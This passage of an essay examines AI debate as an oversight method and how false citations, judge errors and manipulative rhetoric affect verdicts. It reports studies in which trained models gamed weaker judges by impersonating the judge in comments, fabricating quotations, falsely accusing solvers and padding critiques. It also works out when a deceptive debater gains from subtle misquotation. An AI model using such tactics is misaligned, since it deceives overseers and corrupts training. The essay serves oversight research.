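Irving and colleagues also proposed giving each debater access to the other's activations, the numbers a model computes as it works. They thought this would make deliberate lies trivial to discover. It would not reveal errors that both debaters learned from the same outdated textbook, since neither would be lying.

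Debate researchers have worried more about obfuscated arguments than about errors that both debaters share. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know there is a flaw, but neither can find it with a reasonable amount of computation. The judge still hears that something is wrong, whereas a shared error draws no objection because neither debater suspects it.

### Whether a false citation pays

Training rewards whatever wins, so a developer needs to know whether false citations do. Suppose, with invented figures, that a debater defending a wrong answer wins 40% of the time without a false citation. A false citation raises this to 60% if the opponent fails to expose it and cuts it to 5% if the opponent succeeds. If the opponent exposes it with probability p, the debater's chance of winning is

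60% × (1 − p) + 5% × p = 60% − 55% × p.

This falls to 40% when p is 20/55, or about 0.36, so the false citation helps unless the opponent exposes it more than 36% of the time. If each of the four steps worked three times in four, the opponent would fall just short of that rate.

The threshold depends on how the judge reacts to exposure.

| Chance of winning after exposure | Exposure rate needed to deter |
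|---|---|
| 0% | more than 33% |
| 5% | more than 36% |
| 20% | more than 50% |
| 30% | more than 67% |
| 40% | no rate is enough |

In the last row, the judge ignores the exposed citation and the debater goes back to its original 40%, so it loses nothing even when exposure is certain. An exposed fabrication should only return the judge's belief about additive Q to roughly where it started, but if the debater isn't penalised, training will favour another attempt. Irving and colleagues advise judges to punish misleading behaviour that the other side reveals, even if the result leaves the original question unanswered. The judge can do this by naming a winner for the training signal and separately recording how likely the claim is.

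Harsh penalties for citation errors also hurt honest debaters. About 8% of quotations in medical papers are seriously wrong, mostly without intent to deceive. If a debater made errors at that rate, ten citations would include at least one serious error 57% of the time. If one exposed error always lost the debate, the side with the right answer would often lose, and both sides would learn to cite less. It seems better to scale the penalty to how much the argument depended on the citation.

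A debater that is already losing risks less by citing a false source. Suppose it has a 10% chance of winning, which a false citation raises to 30% if unexposed and cuts to 5% if exposed. The opponent must expose the citation more than 80% of the time to deter the debater from using it. Irving and colleagues suggested awarding graded scores instead of a win or loss, which would make some of these gambles less attractive.

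The averages are also misleading because a debater can choose which kind of false citation to use. In the first example, the opponent exposes an invented reference 90% of the time, and a debater that uses one wins about 11% of its debates. The opponent exposes a subtle overstatement of a real article only 20% of the time, and a debater that uses one wins 49%. Training would eliminate the invented references and encourage the overstatements. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes the general pattern, in which optimisation leaves an AI's mistakes concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

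Penalties alone may not be enough to prevent fabricated citations. Judges have imposed increasingly severe sanctions, yet Liu, Stammbach and Henderson found that the number of court filings with fabricated citations was still growing. Many of these filers did not know that the citations were false, and someone who files one lawsuit has little chance to learn from a sanction. An AI debater trains on thousands of debates, and penalties change its behaviour whether or not it has anything like knowledge of its errors. So penalties may work better on AI debaters than on litigants, if somebody finds the errors.

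### The judge as an oracle

Mathematical work on debate usually replaces the judge with an oracle, a black box that answers any question without giving reasons. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) use the oracle to represent human judgement and any other outside feedback, such as search results or sensor readings. They suppose that people could check a solution through a very long series of oracle answers. Under their assumptions, debate can then check it with a fixed number of answers, however long the series. In their example of a long legal contract, a human rater would need to see only a few sentences.

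In these theorems, the correct answer is whatever the long procedure would reach with its oracle. If the oracle is a doctor in 1980 who says that bacteria cannot live in the stomach, an honest debater wins by arguing from that answer. If the oracle includes search results, a planted page counts as one of its answers. The theorems therefore show how to apply a small amount of judgement to a large problem, but they take the quality of that judgement as given.

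The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues, in the version that UK AISI (the UK AI Security Institute) posted in 2025, explicitly lists "good human input" as a key assumption. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and this one concerns an AI that does research inside an AI company. The sketch describes a hypothetical process that writes out every argument and counterargument and consults a simulated human judge at the end of each branch. That process would take far too much computation to run, and debate is meant to reach the same answer with far less.

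Random mistakes by the judges should cancel out over training, but systematic ones will not. A developer would therefore have to show that systematic mistakes are rare, both in the human judges and in the model that imitates them. UK AISI suggests measuring people's accuracy in subjects like mathematics, where others can verify the answers, but warns that the results may not carry over to other subjects. They seem especially unlikely to carry over to testimony, because someone checking a step in a proof doesn't need to trust anybody's report. UK AISI expects good human input to be one of the most challenging parts of the argument.

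### Why reading little can still mean checking a lot

In separate theoretical work, *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study how much of a debate the judge has to read. They define Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits (zeros and ones) that the judge must read to decide the debate correctly. The bits may come from the debaters' messages or from the input, the data that the question is about.

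The main technique is easy to follow for a calculation with a million simple steps, each of which combines two earlier results:

1. Alice writes down the result of every step.
2. Bob points to one step where Alice's result does not follow from the two results it combines.
3. The verifier reads which step Bob chose. A number up to a million takes about 20 bits.
4. The verifier reads Alice's result for that step and the two results that went into it, which takes 3 more bits, and checks whether they fit.

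The verifier has read about 23 bits of a transcript that contains more than a million. Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one bit. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues prove that for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the verifier reads grows only with the logarithm of the input size.

The measure counts every bit the verifier reads equally, so it leaves out the work of checking a source. A bit of Alice's message tells the verifier only what Alice wrote, while a bit of the input is a fact, because the verifier holds the input and nobody can forge it. For additive Q, the equivalent of the input would be what happened to the patients in the trial, which the judge cannot read. The nearest substitute is the article, which may take ten minutes or a paid subscription to open.

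So a debate could narrow a long report down to one question, such as whether a table lists 14 cases. The judge could follow the narrowing in seconds but would need much longer to answer the question. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and they list the effect of adding questions for humans to answer among their open problems.

Li and colleagues' protocol gives an idea of how many such questions there might be. Suppose the claim about published papers has three layers, each with a one in four chance that Bob's random pick leads towards a false entry. One debate then has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching the lie, and it takes about 190 debates, each ending in a human judgement, to reach 95%. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better in the total number of questions Bob and the judge ask. The calculation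 assumes that Bob picks at random, because he may be unable to tell which claims are false. With citations, he can often tell by opening the articles, and one debate may then be enough.

### Allowing for some wrong answers

Since judges make systematic mistakes, a protocol might try to tolerate a limited number of them. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, starts from the assumption that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, without anyone knowing which. "Fraction" has to refer to some pool of questions, such as those that people normally receive. Alice argues that a statement is true, Bob tries to refute her, and Bob gets an extra power:

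1. Bob chooses a rule that marks some questions as unreliable. It may mark no more than a fraction ε of the pool.
2. The debate goes ahead.
3. If the debate puts a marked question to the judge, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that would survive errors on any fraction ε of the questions. An argument for additive Q that rests entirely on one encyclopedia would fail, because Bob could mark the questions about that encyclopedia. An argument that also had separate support from trials and hospital records would be harder to defeat.

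Bob's rule would be far too long to write out, so Irving proposes freezing a copy of Bob and asking the copy whether to mark each question. Resetting the copy to the same state before each question keeps it from changing its rule to suit the debate. Sampling questions from the pool shows whether it marks too many. But the copy would need to have worked out its strategy in advance, which Irving concedes could be very hard.

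The choice of pool raises a more serious problem. The questions at the ends of debates between trained debaters may look nothing like the questions people normally get, because a debater gains by steering towards those the judge gets wrong. Suppose a judge gets only 1 in 100 ordinary questions wrong, and a debater can end the debate on any of 200 such questions. There is an 87% chance that the judge would get at least one of the 200 wrong, so the judge could be wrong in most debates.

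Irving points out that developers may not know the ordinary pool of questions, but they can at least observe which questions trained debaters ask. Those questions could serve as the pool instead, but this requires the much stronger assumption that the judge is right on nearly all of them.

In the comments, Wei Dai asked how anyone could determine ε when there is often no correct answer to compare the judge's with. Irving replied that teams with more time and expertise can sometimes get more accurate answers, which would give some idea of how often an ordinary judge is wrong. He also suggested raising ε until the method stops making progress on useful tasks, then lowering it a little, though he admitted this was not an amazing option. It would show how much error the method can allow for, but the judge's actual error rate could be higher.

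Wei Dai also gave an example in which the protocol seems too strict. Suppose the debate is about whether a particular computer program ever stops running, and an oracle can answer that question for any program. Bob can mark every question that bears on this program, because those questions are a tiny fraction of the questions about all programs. Alice then wins only if she can prove her answer without the oracle.

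The same problem arises with Additive Q if the pool is everything people ask. Questions about the additive are surely far less than 1% of that pool, so Bob could mark all of them, including whether the article reports an increase in kidney stones. Alice would then lose even if the additive were harmful and every citation were sound.

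## What debate experiments show about evidence the judge cannot see

Whether a lie about a document is easier to refute than to tell depends on how debaters and judges behave in practice. Researchers have often studied this with experiments in which the debaters read a text and a judge who cannot see it chooses between two claims about it. A person who cannot open the article on additive Q is in much the same position as the judge.

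### Stories that only the debaters could read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that used science fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. Each story came with difficult questions that had one right answer and one plausible wrong one. Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debate team, served as debaters and judges. Two debaters read the story and defended opposite answers. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew the quotes were word for word. The judge saw nothing else of the story. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue.

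The judges had almost no other information about the answer, and in 91% of debates they began within five points of 50%. They reached the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If the two methods were equally good, a gap that large would appear about 4% of the time. Debates also took fewer rounds and revealed less of the story (3.5% on average, compared with 5.8%). Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge can believe a statement without a quotation if an informed opponent does not refute it, whereas a consultant has to support every claim. The comparison was not fully controlled, because they added consultancy partway through and the participants changed over time.

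Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. GPT-4 used evidence badly, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates had already been quoted, compared with 3% for people. It was also worse at deceiving judges, fooling them in 13% of the consultancies where it defended a wrong answer, compared with 40% for human consultants.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got stronger arguments from AI debaters on the same kind of story. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy of the model picked the most persuasive. AI models and 21 trained people then judged the debates.

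| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | not measured |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | not measured |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | AI model | 76% | 54% | 48% |

People who could read the stories scored 89% on a broader set of similar questions, so the debates gave human judges most of the accuracy that reading would have given them. Khan and colleagues also found that AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. More persuasive consultants mainly got better at defending wrong answers.

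These debaters are several generations old, and current models would quote and argue far better. How the experiments handled evidence still matters because later work borrowed their approach.

### What the quote tool guarantees

Both experiments relied on verified quotes. Khan and colleagues' tool works as follows:

1. The debater marks a passage as a quotation from the story.
2. A program removes punctuation and capital letters from the passage and from the story.
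3. It searches the story for exactly that string of words.
4. It labels the passage as verified if it finds the string and as unverified if it does not.

The judge is told to trust only verified quotes. Verification shows only that the words appear in that order somewhere in the story, so a quote taken out of context would pass, as would a false paraphrase like those in the corrected Delaware brief. Because the program removes punctuation, a debater could even turn a character's question, "The captain sold the map?", into a statement. The opponent is responsible for exposing such tricks.

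To find out what verified quotes contribute, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo act as both advocate and judge, and let advocates present only arguments, only verified quotes, or both, as in the main experiment. The judge was less accurate with arguments alone than with both, because an advocate with the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was much more accurate with quotes alone than with both, so the advocates' own words helped the wrong side more than the right one. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in the main experiment because they are closer to how people use language models.

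AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotes despite their instructions and the labels. Human judges probably paid more attention to the labels. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes.

Khan and colleagues also examined all 161 cases in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. In 74% of the wrong verdicts after consultancy, the judge had failed to draw the key evidence out of a consultant who avoided quoting it. The judge cannot easily tell whether such a consultant is hiding a passage or no such passage exists. In 67% of the wrong verdicts after debate, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly, often overlooking one that would have settled the question. An opponent therefore corrects selective quotation only if it finds the missing passage. The opponent in these debates had only one short story to search, but for additive Q, the missing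 passage might be in an article that neither debater has mentioned.

The worry in the previous section about penalties for honest mistakes also has some support. Michael and colleagues did not tell judges to punish lies heavily, but judges usually ruled against a debater they caught in an obvious lie. In 8% of the wrong verdicts after debate, the debater defending the right answer had said something false and the opponent had exposed it. One debater defending the right answer lied on purpose, thinking it would help.

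Khan and colleagues limit their conclusion to debates where debaters can show the judge verified evidence. Without such evidence, they write, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. They leave open how well the method would work if debaters had to quote published research on a scientific question.

### When the judge can see everything the debaters can

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine sets of questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and all the judges were AI models, most of them weaker than the debaters. For three of the sets, the debaters had an article that the judge could not read, plus a tool for verifying quotes. For the other six, which included mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the debaters and the judge had the same information.

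Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weak comparison, because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half of the time. They therefore also compared debate with a judge who answered the question alone. On the hidden-article questions, debate beat a judge who had not read the article but not one who had. On the other questions, debate gave a small advantage or none.

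The experiments also let the AI choose which answer to defend, which is closer to ordinary use. In consultancy, the judge was equally convinced whether the AI had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In debate, the judge followed the AI's wrong choices much less often, but also followed its right choices slightly less often.

Results with newer models are mixed too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* includes tests in which AI judges with no assigned belief read debates about real scientific topics. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

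One possible reason is that some judges do not check what the debaters tell them. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI propose a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle and a second AI agree or disagree with it. The judge, a weaker AI model, could see the problem and the solution. In three of five pairings of models, the critic made the judge better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge endorsed 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong ones. In the other two, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and after hearing from it the judge checked the solution much less often, summarising the critic's disagreement when it could have verified it.

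Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the two problems occurred together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Elasky and colleagues also suggest that some of the gains in the hidden-story experiments came from debaters fetching evidence for the judge. If so, debate should help least when the judge already has the article on additive Q and reads the disputed passage.

### A few questions for a fact-checker

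In 2026 a researcher tested a middle case, in which the judge could not see the text but could ask a limited number of questions about it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them. For each question, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model, read the description of that world and debated it, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one.

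The judge was either another copy of that model or a much smaller one, Llama 3 8B. It read the debate but not the description. Before ruling, it could ask a fact-checker, another copy of the larger model, whether the text supported particular statements. The fact-checker had the description and could reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

| Fact-checks allowed | Dishonest side wins, 70B judge | Dishonest side wins, 8B judge |
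|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% (39 debates) | not tested |

A few fact-checks seem to have made the judges worse. In the debates that went wrong only after fact-checking, about 60% of the larger judge's new errors came from the fact-checker wrongly rejecting something the honest debater had said. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment and did not say whether it was disputed, but the fact-checker answered "no".

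About 80% of the smaller judge's new errors came instead from checking a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, receiving a "yes" and concluding that this debater had the better case. People make a similar mistake when they confirm that an article on additive Q exists and then believe the AI's whole argument.

Invented figures show how little one check should count. Suppose that 99% of an honest debater's statements are true, and that 80% of a dishonest debater's are too, since a good liar mostly tells the truth. Suppose also that the fact-checker confirms 95% of true statements and rejects 90% of false ones. It will then reject about 6% of the honest debater's statements and 22% of the dishonest debater's. A judge who is 95% sure which side is honest should still be 83% sure after the fact-checker rejects one of that side's statements. If the fact-checker instead confirms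 one of the other side's statements, the judge should still be 94% sure.

Each percentage for 0 to 5 checks comes from 318 debates, three on each of 106 questions. Debates on the same question tend to end the same way, so the percentages are less certain than they would be with 318 independent debates. If debates on the same question always ended the same way, there would be only as much information as in 106 independent debates. In that case, the larger judge's rise from 6 wrong verdicts to 28 with one check would still be a little more than two standard errors, so it is probably real, but its result with five checks and the smaller judge's increases could be due to chance.

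The perfect score with twenty checks is weak evidence that the checks helped, because a judge with a true error rate of 1.9% would get 39 debates in a row right about 47% of the time. The low starting error rate also casts doubt on the whole set-up. A judge who knew nothing about the fictional world still chose correctly 98% of the time, so the dishonest debater cannot have been very convincing. Fact-checks might be more useful against a better liar.

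### Misleading a judge without inventing facts

In the experiment on jargon, length and faulty logic by Liu and colleagues, 369 human judges each read one of 68 AI-written debates about a detective story. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The debaters' instructions banned invented facts and outside evidence, but the 8.6-point shift in verdicts still occurred (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

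Of the four manipulations, jargon is the closest to a false appeal to authority, because it makes a debater sound like an expert without adding any information. It moved verdicts by an estimated 7.2 points, but the interval runs from about −4 to about 18, so the experiment does not establish that jargon works on its own. The same is true of the other three, although all four estimates are in the same direction.

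Liu and colleagues tested each manipulated debate on six AI models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. The pooled figure is therefore probably higher than untested rhetoric would produce. But a developer who trained debaters to win would similarly select for persuasive rhetoric.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side, which accused the real culprit, spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may explain the difference, but there were only four stories, and the same side always spoke first in debates about a given story. The two stories in which the honest side spoke second may have been harder.

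People who noticed the manipulation resisted it better. The 30% who correctly named the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Among people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Careful readers may be more likely to notice manipulation, focus on evidence and judge correctly, so these figures do not show that reminding people to look at the evidence would help.

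*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) explains how a judge can verify the right statement and still be left with an interpretation a debater chose. Suppose the article reports kidney stones in 3 of every 1,000 people who ate additive Q and 2 of every 1,000 who did not. One debater quotes "a 50% increase" and the other "one extra case per thousand". Both quotes could pass the tool, but a judge who saw only the first might take the risk much more seriously than one who saw only the second.

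### What training to win does to debaters

Unlike the debaters described so far, those in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) were trained against their judge. The training used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI model supplies the ratings that people give in RLHF. A Gemini model learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker Gemini model judged whether each answer was right. In the debate version, the first model also learned to play a critic who attacked the solution.

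Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers did this. The judge's approval rose while accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked slightly higher (74.7%, compared with 72.6%) and did not collapse afterwards. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

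In early trials without a word limit, the critic also learned to win unfairly. Its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, apparently because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to produce tricks against the judge unless developers add restrictions of this kind.

The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its written response to under 50 words. The critic now routinely fabricated quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question, and it easily swayed the judge. The judge could see both the question and the solution, so it could presumably have caught many of these falsehoods by checking. When the solver could reply, the judge returned to the mathematical details, and its accuracy nearly matched that of the stronger judge without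 a solver reply. The replies were less encouraging, since they used bold text, capital letters and accusations against the critic.

In a result that bears directly on the detective story experiment, some critics were told to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws. After training, they attacked correct solutions just like critics told to argue against every solution. Similar training might also lead debaters to ignore a ban on inventing facts. Software that rejects invented quotations does not depend on the debater's cooperation.

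### When the source itself may be wrong

A verified quote is much weaker evidence in real life than in a debate experiment about a story. If the story says that the captain sold the map, then he did, because nothing outside the text can contradict it. But an article on additive Q may be wrong even if a debater quotes it exactly.

| Type of false appeal | What these experiments show |
|---|---|
| Invented quotation | The quote tool exposes it. Without the tool, a trained critic used it successfully against a weak AI judge |
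| False paraphrase | Debaters could use it, but the results combine it with other errors |
| Selective quotation | It was a major cause of wrong verdicts in consultancy, and an opponent helped |
| Invented or misattributed work | Little, because both debaters had the same known text |
| Several sources with one origin | Little, because there was usually only one text |
| Unreliable source | Little, because the judge could treat the text as true |

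Debate experiments with verified quotes suggest that an opponent can help judges with passages taken out of context. They barely test false appeals to real-world authority, because verifying quotes rules out invented ones and using a single trusted text rules out most other kinds of fabrication.

Rahman and colleagues' experiment and the one in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* come closer, because both used real topics. But they measured how often the judges were right, so they don't show how much a false citation helps the side that uses it.

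Judges' confidence also seems to be a weaker sign of accuracy when they have no text to verify. In Khan and colleagues' debates, human judges who were at least 75% confident were right 94% of the time. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate*, human judges at a similar threshold were right 74% of the time. The questions and confidence scales differed, so the lack of a text may explain only part of the gap.

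Researchers could test this directly by letting debaters cite real articles and, in a random half of the debates, giving the side with the wrong answer one false citation of a known type, such as an article about a different additive. They could then record whether the opponent noticed it, whether the opponent objected, whether the judge looked at it, and how far the verdict moved. That would give a success rate for each of the four steps in an attack on a citation.

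Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that a false citation raises the wrong side's chance of winning from 40% to 60% when the opponent doesn't expose it. An experiment would need about 95 debates with the false citation and 95 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing five types of fault separately would take about 950 debates, roughly the number of verdicts that Khan and colleagues collected in the final phase of their human experiment. If opponents exposed enough of the false citations to halve the difference, the experiment would need about four times as many debates.
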